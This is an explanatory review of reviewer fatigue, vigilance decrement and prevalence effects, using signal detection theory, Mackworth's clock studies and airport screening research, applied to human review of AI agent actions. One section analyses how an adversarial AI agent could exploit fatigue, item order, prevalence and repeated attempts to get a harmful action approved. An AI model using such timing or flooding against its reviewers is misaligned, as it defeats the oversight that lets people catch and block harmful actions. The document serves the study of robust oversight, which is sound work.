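# Reviewer fatigue and sequence effects as weaknesses in human oversight

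## Repeated review and the ways its accuracy can shift

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Much of this work is repetitive. A reviewer approves or blocks each item in a long run, and the items might be code changes, draft letters or commands that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) proposes. Almost all of them are harmless, and the reviewer's job is to catch the rare bad item that should be blocked. Airport security officers and radiologists did this kind of work long before AI agents existed, and psychologists have studied them for decades.

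Reviewer fatigue is a loss of care or accuracy as reviewing goes on. A sequence effect is any influence of earlier items or decisions on the judgment of the current item. Either can lead a reviewer to pass an item at one point in the run and fail the same item at another. Interest in both has grown with coding agents, whose users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review, because a flawless reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% were dangerous. Judging a reviewer requires looking at bad and harmless items separately, and signal detection theory is the standard method for this.

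### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory grew out of research on how people detect faint sounds and lights. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI output for inaccurate or unfair results. The theory distinguishes four outcomes. Blocking a bad item is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Blocking a harmless item is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of bad items blocked and the miss rate is the share approved, so the two sum to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items blocked.

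The theory assumes that these outcomes arise from a single scale of evidence, which is how harmful each item looks to the reviewer. Bad items look worse on average, but the bell curves describing how harmful safe and bad items look overlap, so a clumsy but safe command can look more alarming than a tidy destructive one. The reviewer blocks whatever looks worse than some threshold and approves the rest.

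Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. It measures how well the reviewer can tell bad items from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A reviewer with a higher criterion needs more evidence of harm before blocking, and so approves more items of every kind. (Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative", because the observer is slow to report a signal. In safety work the same reviewer would count as permissive.)

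Both numbers follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

A reviewer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 has a threshold halfway between the peaks, one standard deviation from each, which gives a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If c rises to 0.5 and d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 7%. The miss rate therefore rises from 16% to 31% even though the reviewer is as able as before.

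This change is easy to overlook. If ten of 1,000 items are bad, the first setting produces about 157 false alarms and one or two misses, while the second produces about 66 false alarms and three misses. The share of correct decisions rises from 84% to 93%. A manager who tracked only that share, or only complaints about needless blocking, would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

A fall in the hit rate from 84% to 69% can also come about in other ways. The reviewer might lose sensitivity, or might stop reading some items and approve them by reflex. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, stress that such lapses are a separate cause, which the usual formulas can mistake for a mixture of lower sensitivity and a higher criterion. The arithmetic bears them out:

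| What happens to the reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Criterion rises by 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity halves | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reviewer approves 18% of items unread | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Criterion swings between −0.5 and 0.5 | 81% | 19% | 1.8 | 0 |

The last row matters for sequence effects because an average can hide them. If earlier items push the criterion up half the time and down the other half, the calculated criterion is zero and the effect looks like a slight loss of ability. Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* that, in laboratory listening tasks, a researcher has to sort the trials by what came before them to find such swings.

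Real data add two complications. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the first: when a reviewer almost never raises a false alarm, a change in criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. If a reviewer's d′ stays at 3 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5, hits drop from 69% to 50% and false alarms from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a test with a hundred harmless items, the most likely number of false alarms is zero both times. The researcher then sees fewer hits with no change in false alarms, and wrongly infers that d′ has fallen.

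The second complication is that the formula for d′ assumes bad and harmless items have equal spread, but bad items often vary more. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked professional airport screeners to work normally in some blocks and, in others, to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. For prohibited items familiar from training, the stricter instruction raised the hit rate from 79% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 9% to 25%. Calculated d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would suggest that the screeners had become worse at telling prohibited items from harmless ones. Eye tracking did not support that reading, since their gaze landed on the prohibited item about equally often under both instructions. The apparent loss disappeared when the researchers used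 a measure that allows for unequal spread, dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)], where s is the spread of the harmless items divided by that of the bad ones, here set at 0.6. By the same logic, a tiring reviewer whose criterion rises may show a higher d′, which could mask a real loss of sensitivity.

### How each effect would appear

The vigilance decrement is a decline in how often reviewers detect bad items as they spend longer on a task. It can appear as a rise in the criterion or a fall in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate find a rising criterion across most of the literature, while the evidence on whether sensitivity falls has shifted repeatedly since 1963. They conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of very low false-alarm rates or of lapses, but reject the view that sensitivity never falls. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*,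 call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and treat its explanation as still open.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of bad items when bad items are rare. It comes mainly from a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that appeared in either about half of the images or 1–30% of them. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, and sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects. The shift was also larger when participants were told after every image whether they had been right, and few reviewers outside a laboratory get that feedback.

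A higher criterion for rare targets is partly a sensible response to the odds. The criterion that maximises the share of correct decisions is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, where p is the proportion of bad items. With d′ = 2 and one bad item in a hundred, c is 2.3. The reviewer then catches only about a tenth of the bad items but is still right 99% of the time. Setting c = 0 would be best only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that rewards reviewers for speed and few complaints therefore encourages a high criterion, regardless of its written policies.

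Assimilation means judging an item as more like the previous one, and contrast means judging it as less like it. Both usually appear as a criterion that shifts from item to item, which looks like a small loss of sensitivity in averaged data. The two can occur together. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* cites a 1968 experiment by Holland and Lockhead in which listeners' loudness judgments moved toward the sound just before and away from the sounds two to five places back. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* found that people's orientation judgments moved toward their own previous answer and away from the previous stimulus.

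These two influences can conflict for a reviewer. After approving a harmless item, the reviewer may lean toward approving the next one, but if that item is bad, it also stands out more by contrast. It is hard to predict which influence will be stronger. The influence of the previous response also tends to be small. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which it explained 2.9% of the variance in loudness estimates. They did find stronger and longer-lasting bias on some trials, and expected it after unbroken runs of the same answer with the same result. But their listeners were comparing two identical tones, so the tones provided no evidence that could counteract the bias.

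Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or approve regardless of content. It therefore shifts only the reviewer's criterion, in a direction that depends on how the question is worded. An agreeable reviewer lets more through when asked "Approve this?" but might block more when asked "Is anything wrong here?" Jones and colleagues found something similar in twelve newcomers to a listening task, who at first leaned toward answering "yes". This bias was gone by the third session, after 1,200 trials. "Yes" in that task meant that a signal was present, which for a reviewer corresponds to blocking, so the result is not evidence that newcomers approve too much.

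Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or type of item that a person has met many times. It can affect a reviewer's criterion or sensitivity. A reviewer who still reads each request but has come to expect nothing bad has a higher criterion. A reviewer who clicks before reading a request has no sensitivity for that item, because they haven't taken in the evidence.

### When an effect is large enough to exploit

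Unlike a bag in an airport queue, an AI agent can often choose when its work is reviewed. It decides how to split a task into steps, how many requests to make and which comes first. This raises the question of whether anyone who both produces the items and controls their order, number or timing can place a bad item where it is most likely to pass.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review and approval becomes reflexive. This can happen without hostile intent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that sends a person five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. *AI Agents Push Humans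 Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking whether an agent's style grows more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, a sign that the agent may be adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it.

Fatigue and sequence effects can exist without being large enough to help an adversarial model, meaning an AI system that tries to get a bad item approved. A study with enough data can establish a difference of a fraction of a percentage point, but a difference that small would give a model almost no advantage in choosing where to put a single bad item. A rise in the miss rate from 16% to 31% would give it a considerable advantage.

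The gain also depends on the item. If the reviewer in the worked example sees a blatant bad item, four standard deviations above the average harmless one, raising the criterion by 0.5 lowers the chance of catching it only from 99.9% to 99.4%. Criterion shifts mostly help borderline items get through. Lapses are more dangerous with blatant items, because a reviewer who approves 18% of items unread lets through 18% of even the most blatant bad ones.

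An effect is exploitable only if it is predictable for the particular reviewer as well as large on average. Ten of the 31 screeners studied by Sterchi and colleagues barely changed how often they rejected bags, even when told to. For the prevalence effect, Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a shift anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the average. Prevalence is simple to manipulate, though, because anyone who can add harmless items to the stream can make bad ones rarer. To exploit a sequence effect, a model would need information about whether the last few items had made this reviewer more or less likely to approve the next one. An agent with access to each approval and how long it took has some of that information.

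The benefit of careful placement also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If one blocked item leads to an investigation, a model that has raised its chance of success to 31% through placement still faces a 69% chance of exposure. If a blocked item has no consequences, ten independent attempts at the ordinary miss rate of 16% give an 82% chance that at least one gets through, and careful placement raises that to about 98%. The order of items therefore matters most when a model can try only once or twice.

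Testing whether a model could help a bad item get approved by changing its position requires comparing similar items in different positions. In many workplaces, late items differ from early ones because someone has sorted them by urgency, difficulty or type. A higher approval rate at the end of the day may then reflect easier items, in which case moving a bad item there would not improve its chance of approval.

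## The Mackworth clock: attention over two hours of watching

Research on the vigilance decrement began during the Second World War, when British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for small blips from German submarines. The longer they had been on watch, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume, notes that these operators were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took on the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). The Royal Air Force wanted to know why its operators missed submarines and how long a watch should last.

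Mackworth reduced the radar watch to a pointer on a blank white face. The pointer moved one step every second, like the hand of a clock, and occasionally jumped two steps. The participant's only task was to report the double jumps. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in each half-hour, which is about one in every 150 moves. A double jump left no trace on the dial, so participants could not check afterward whether they had missed one.

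In the two-hour version of the test, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined slowly over the remaining ninety minutes. Later studies found that most of the loss came even earlier. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 review in which the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond to any that stays up for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Performance on that task drops within three minutes, so how soon attention declines depends on the task.

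Mackworth also tested ways to prevent the decline, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when they were called after an hour and urged to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and was told to expect more signals then. The warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline. The practical advice was to limit watches to about half an hour, and the air force sharply shortened its operators' spells at the screen.

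### What makes the decline steeper

The pace of events has a large effect on detection. An event is anything the observer has to check, whether or not it is a target. When events come faster, people detect fewer targets and their performance falls more steeply, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. Irregular timing also lowers performance, because observers can no longer rest between events. Targets are easier to detect when their signals are stronger or last longer, although the benefit of a longer signal levels off at about four seconds.

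Whether sensitivity falls also depends on memory. In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman compared two listening tasks. In one, listeners heard bursts of noise and had to detect a tone hidden in some of them, so everything they needed was present at once. In the other, they heard a series of tones and had to detect the slightly louder ones, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes, and one in 15 was a target at both speeds. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if the criterion rose. Sensitivity (d′) fell only when the sounds came fast and the listener had to rely on memory. A second experiment, with flashing lights, gave the same pattern. Sensitivity fell when both lights dimmed together, but not when one was dimmer than the other.

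This rule did not last. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. They measured the fall in sensitivity from the first to the last part of each session and divided it by the variability of the scores. The resulting average was 0.71, and most conditions showed some loss. The figures below are their averages, as reported by Klein and Feltmate, with the number of conditions in brackets.

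| What the observer judges | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Sights or sounds, against a remembered standard | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Letters, digits or other symbols, against a remembered standard | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |
| Sights or sounds, with everything present at once | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Letters, digits or other symbols, with everything present at once | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |

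In the first row, the loss nearly doubles when events speed up, which fits Parasuraman's account. The largest average is in the third row, for slow tasks that made no demand on memory. This does not fit the account, though the average comes from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more common than earlier reviewers had thought.

The effect size of 0.71 is in different units from d′, so it can't be read as a fall of 0.71 in d′. In a 1977 review, John Swets, one of the founders of signal detection theory, reported that where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. For a reviewer who starts with a d′ of 2 and a threshold midway between the two curves, a 20% fall would lower the hit rate from 84% to 79%.

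### Lost sensitivity, a higher criterion or lapses

Researchers have disagreed about what declines during a watch since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decline to a rising criterion, meaning that participants became less willing to report a signal. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity (d′) fell, even in a version of the clock test where participants had to choose between alternatives and so had no criterion to raise. Reluctance to report is a poor explanation for that result, but lapses in attention could still explain it, since a person who has stopped watching has to guess.

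The dispute now centers on false alarms. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that false alarms are so rare in recent, easy vigilance tasks that a rising criterion can look like lost sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the remaining words named common objects. A second group also saw occasional animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and appeared as often as the targets did. Across all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. But when the researchers compared the targets with only the confusable animals, the second group's sensitivity held steady while its criterion still rose.

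Fraulini and colleagues replied that this argument ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. The experiment shows that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be an artefact in one kind of task, but it cannot explain the older studies in which false alarms were common and d′ still fell.

In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method. They varied the strength of the targets and plotted the detection rate against strength, early and late in the session. Lower sensitivity flattens this curve, a higher criterion shifts it sideways, and lapses lower its ceiling, because a person who is not attending misses even the strongest targets. They found all three changes. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of data, they found evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that studies since 2021 support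 only the criterion shift and lapses as robust causes, though two of them also worked on that reanalysis, so their assessment is not independent. A rising criterion is still the best-supported part of the decrement, and lapses have become a better-supported explanation for much of the rest.

### Why performance declines

The most widely held explanation for the decline is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. On this view, a heavier workload should steepen the decline, rest should reverse it, and a change of task should help only if the new task draws on different resources. The main rival explanation is understimulation, in which the task is so dull that the mind drifts. A heavier workload should then help, up to a point, and so should almost any change of activity.

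Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested these predictions against each other. They showed 266 students a small oval every 1.2 seconds and asked them to press a key if it appeared slightly further from the centre of the screen than usual. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for about the same time while a countdown showed how long was left. A second group switched to looking for a rare letter, and a third carried on. All three groups then did the original task again. Sensitivity, measured by A′ (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after rest, but fell from 0.910 to 0.886 after the letter task and from 0.908 to 0.883 after continuous work. Responses slowed by 18, 33 and 70 milliseconds respectively.

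Changing the task therefore did not improve accuracy, though it limited the slowing. This favours exhausted resources over boredom as the explanation, since a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a search for letters. However, the differences in A′ are small, and Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ can fall when only the criterion changes, so some of the apparent change in ability may be a change in willingness to respond.

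Evidence on workload is more mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people monitored three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal, as the resource account predicts. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, which fits the understimulation account better. Even so, they missed many signals throughout.

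In a third family of explanations, observers save effort on purpose because close attention is tiring and rarely rewarded. If so, a good enough reason to try should restore performance without any rest. Mackworth's telephone call seems to fit, although it was also an interruption. The danger-zone warning also gave people a reason to try, but it changed nothing. A related proposal is that observers begin by overestimating how common targets are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. In 1978, Craig found strong support for this in 30 published studies. The proposal explains a rising criterion well, but not why a break completely restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, since signals were just as rare afterwards. Klein and Feltmate don't expect any single theory to prevail, and think several of these causes usually operate together.

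Hancock (2013, *In search of vigilance*) objects to how all of this research frames the decrement. He calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. He argues that people required to stare at a display on which almost nothing happens adapt sensibly by giving it less attention, and researchers then record this as the observer's failing. Hancock would hold the designers of the display and the job responsible, and he thinks forced watching also explains why people find long vigils stressful.

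Radar operators were missing submarines before Mackworth built his clock, so the problem did not begin in the laboratory. But their watches were also enforced monitoring, which makes this history compatible with Hancock's broader argument. Animal studies complicate that argument a little. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar decline in jumping spiders and report that caffeine reduced it, so at least part of the effect may not depend on how an observer regards the job.

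### From a clock to a document

Broadbent concluded from the literature in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when a signal stays visible instead of vanishing. This result matters most for reviewing AI output, because a code change or a draft letter stays on the screen. A reviewer whose attention wanders for ten seconds can reread the paragraph, whereas Mackworth's participants could not see a missed double jump again. The clock is a closer model for someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past live and has to step in before the next one.

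Most reviewers of documents also set their own pace. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, cite a study of inspectors who tested aircraft parts for four hours and took breaks when they chose. Their hits and false alarms did not change significantly between the first and second halves of the session. But trained inspectors who looked for flaws with fluorescent dye found fewer as time went on, even though flaws in metal parts don't disappear. Three-minute breaks every 20 minutes improved their work, but only in two-hour sessions during the day.

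The findings on memory may also apply to reviewers. A reviewer who judges each output against a policy read that morning relies on a remembered standard, much as Parasuraman's listeners did, and keeping the policy on screen would remove some of the load on memory. This extrapolates from small differences in loudness to questions of meaning. The closest match in the 1995 meta-analysis, symbols judged against a remembered standard, covers only eight conditions.

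Reviewers can miss an item that stays on the screen if they stop looking too soon. Ghylin and colleagues analysed four hours of work by 66 airport screeners. Over that time, hits and false alarms both fell, sensitivity held steady, and the screeners spent less time searching each image. Someone reviewing a long document can likewise stop before reaching the line that should have led them to reject it.

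## Airport baggage screening: rare threats, time limits and planted test images

Screeners who cut a search short may do so because searching almost never turns up a threat. According to Caruso and colleagues, well below 1% of bags contain one. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured the prevalence effect in 2005 by asking volunteers to search imitation baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If their sensitivity was the same in both conditions, their criterion for reporting a target rose by nearly one standard deviation.

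Looking away at the wrong moment does not explain these misses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an image in a screening task stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, whereas Mackworth's double jumps could not be seen afterwards. Rare targets were also missed more often even when they were no harder to see. In a similar experiment that Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers searching for the same guns and knives missed about 20% when half the bags contained a weapon and about 40% when one bag in 50 did.

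Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a Boston hospital at a rate of one or two a week. The radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers, while a group of radiologists who read all 100 in a single session missed 12%. Part of that gap may come from the setting, since people who know they are in a study may search harder. A study of newly trained US airport officers avoids this problem because the same people searched five sets of bags, with threats common only in the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that their detection improved in that set and that the improvement carried over into the fifth.

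The largest data set comes from a smartphone game called Airport Scanner, whose players search simulated X-rays for 78 kinds of prohibited item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When they did appear, players found them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players had nothing at stake. They also had less practice with the rarest items, so the gap reflects unfamiliarity as well as low expectations.

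Real reviewers face the same combination. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of screening mammograms, but one sign of it, a distortion of the breast's normal structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Frequently finding one kind of target doesn't necessarily help reviewers find another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe's group in which people searched for a gun that appeared in 1% of images. They also had to report a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images, but this did not make them any better at finding the gun. When people were told to find any tool, however, seeing one tool frequently did help them detect a rare one.

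### Giving up sooner and demanding more evidence

The leading explanation of the effect involves two thresholds. The criterion is how closely an object must resemble a threat before searchers report it. The quitting threshold is the point at which they stop looking and clear the bag. When threats are rare, searchers demand more evidence before reporting one and stop looking sooner.

Searchers who give up early clear bags faster and miss threats they never looked at, while searchers with a higher criterion dismiss threats they did look at and also raise fewer false alarms. Researchers have found both patterns. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare, and that their hits and false alarms both fall.

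A simpler possibility is that people get so used to pressing the "clear" button that they press it even when they have seen the target. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff gave searchers a chance to correct their last response, and the prevalence effect disappeared. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that neither they nor another team could reproduce this result, and that Mitroff later published evidence of the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe conclude that such slips matter in easy searches but cannot explain the misses in difficult ones.

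Speed alone does not explain the effect either. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes their finding that false alarms rose, as they would if people lowered their criterion for reporting a target, but that people did not answer "target present" any faster. If people were only rushing to give the more common answer, those responses should have sped up.

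### The 20-minute limit

European rules limit continuous X-ray viewing to 20 minutes. The screener then takes a ten-minute break or moves to another job at the checkpoint. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, say the limit did not come from research on X-ray screening. An airport security expert told them it probably came from vigilance experiments. US officers had a 30-minute limit, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) describe its origin as unclear.

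The best evidence for a limit close to 20 minutes comes from a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, who analysed an airport's records of sessions lasting up to half an hour. The hit rate did not change with time overall, but when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The miss rate in these sessions rose from 6% to 13%, mostly after 20 minutes, when European screeners must stop. When images came more slowly, the hit rate held steady.

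Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested professional screeners on a simulated task for 60 minutes. One group rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without a break. Performance did not decline in either group, although the breaks reduced distress. When one bag in eight contained a prohibited item, screeners raised fewer false alarms in the second 20 minutes than in the first, and they made decisions faster as the hour went on. Because a simulation can't show how people behave on an ordinary shift, the researchers moved their research to a working airport.

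Researchers randomly assigned airport screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. One group of 22 could screen for up to an hour, stopping earlier if they felt tired, while the other 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. Over four months they inspected 436,512 images. The average hit rate was 85.5% in the first group and 85.7% in the second. This is limited evidence for hour-long sessions, because sessions in the first group averaged only 35 minutes and the screeners who worked longest were those who felt able to continue.

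Within the first group, the effect of time depended on workload. The study's published coefficients imply the following hit rates for a typical screener around midday. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time into a session, and "low" and "high" workload mean one standard deviation below and above the average number of images per minute.

| Workload | Hit rate early in the session | Hit rate late in the session |
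|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The small decline at average workload could be due to chance, but the difference between high and low workloads is statistically reliable. Busy screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for hand searches as the session went on. Buser and colleagues interpret this as a way of saving effort. They could not tell whether sensitivity had fallen or the criterion had risen, because the airport did not record what the searched bags contained.

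Workload was high for only about 15% of images, so preventing high workload would have improved the airport's overall hit rate only slightly. The image rate that counts as busy also varies between airports. The screeners in the longer sessions averaged roughly seven images a minute, which Meuter and Lacherez would have classed as a high rate. A fixed limit in minutes doesn't adjust for these differences. Buser and colleagues propose extending sessions to 30 or 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. The 15 screeners who answered a survey put the ideal session at about 32 minutes and said the work became difficult after about 39.

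Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the explained variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and hour of the day combined. Peltier and Becker cite a laboratory experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found them all. In their own study of 141 students, five measures together explained more than half the variation in performance with rare targets. The strongest predictor was how well the same person searched when targets were common, which an employer can test in minutes. An airport may therefore gain more from selecting its screeners carefully than from shortening their turns at the screen.

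### Threat image projection

An airport does not normally learn about the weapons its screeners miss. The hit rates from working airports come instead from threat image projection, a system that plants artificial threats among real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

1. The software picks an X-ray image of a threat, such as a gun, knife or bomb, from a library.
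2. It superimposes the threat at a random position on the image of a passenger's real bag.
3. The screener has a limited time to respond, which was 20 seconds in the 2023 field study.
4. If the screener flags the bag, the system records a hit and a message explains that the threat was artificial. If the screener clears the bag or runs out of time, the system records a miss and a message says so.
5. If the screener flags a bag with no planted threat, a different message says that the system had not planted one. The bag may still contain something real.

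Screeners of checked baggage never see the passengers, so the software can show them images of entire bags that do not exist. Some of these bags can be harmless, so the software can measure false alarms as well as hits. The cabin baggage version cannot distinguish a false alarm from the discovery of a real weapon, because it records both as alarms on bags without a planted threat.

Planted images are too infrequent to track a screener's attention from one session to the next. Hofer and Schwaninger studied one system that planted a threat in about one in 50 bags and another that showed about one artificial bag for every 30 real ones. In the field study, screeners in the longer sessions saw between five and six planted images per session. A single miss, whether from fatigue or chance, would therefore lower the session's hit rate by nearly 20 percentage points.

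Even months of data may not identify the weaker screeners if the images are too easy. Hofer and Schwaninger compared each cabin screener's hit rates on even and odd days. Across 333 screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months, partly because almost everyone scored close to the maximum. With a harder set of images and 74 screeners of checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. Screeners can also raise their hit rate by flagging more bags, without any improvement in sensitivity. The share of bags without a planted threat that cabin screeners flagged ranged from 0 to 19%.

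Screeners who score well on planted images may still miss objects that people are trying to smuggle through. Claims Journal (2016) reports that US screeners missed banned objects in 67 of 70 attempts in one round of covert tests, a failure rate of 96%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 86% hit rate in the European field study. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), explains that covert testers try to carry objects through the whole checkpoint, so a failure may have happened somewhere other than the X-ray screen. The testers may also have chosen objects that were harder to find.

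The audit office found weaknesses in both kinds of test. Airports' records of planted images were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, and the Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport screening, had not analysed the records nationally. The agency itself decided in 2015 that earlier results from one of its two covert testing programmes were unreliable and had probably overstated its officers' performance.

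### Whether planted targets improve detection

Planting targets might also counteract the prevalence effect by making threats seem less rare. Few other remedies have worked. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Asking people to pick out whatever most resembled a target removed the effect, but it also meant they selected something in every harmless image. When a second team then asked people whether the object they had selected really was a target, the effect returned.

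Wolfe's group had more success in 2007 with bursts of frequent targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 baggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target and volunteers learned after each response whether they were right. With these bursts, the volunteers missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. However, their false alarms increased and their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their criterion for reporting a target. The bursts also added 40% to the number of images.

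Two later studies, of airport officers and of specialists who examine cervical cell samples, found that bursts raised sensitivity as well. Chen and Howe suggest that this happens only with images for which rarity had already lowered sensitivity. Because the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images, they tested a design in which targets stayed common throughout.

Chen and Howe started from an Australian breast-screening service in which two people read every image. They instead assigned each image to one reader and used the time saved to add catch trials, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the proportion of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Volunteers searched for a faint letter T against a noisy background in the first experiment, and for blurred discs that resembled tumours in the second.

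Catch trials lowered the criterion in both experiments, but there was no convincing evidence that they improved sensitivity compared with double reading. With the more realistic discs, hits and false alarms both rose. With the letters, readers took 23 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading, so the workloads differed even though the number of images was the same. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Their study was small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment. The two arrangements also used different rules for a second opinion on suspicious images, which may account for part of the change in criterion. Because the comparison was with double reading, catch trials might still help someone who reviews alone.

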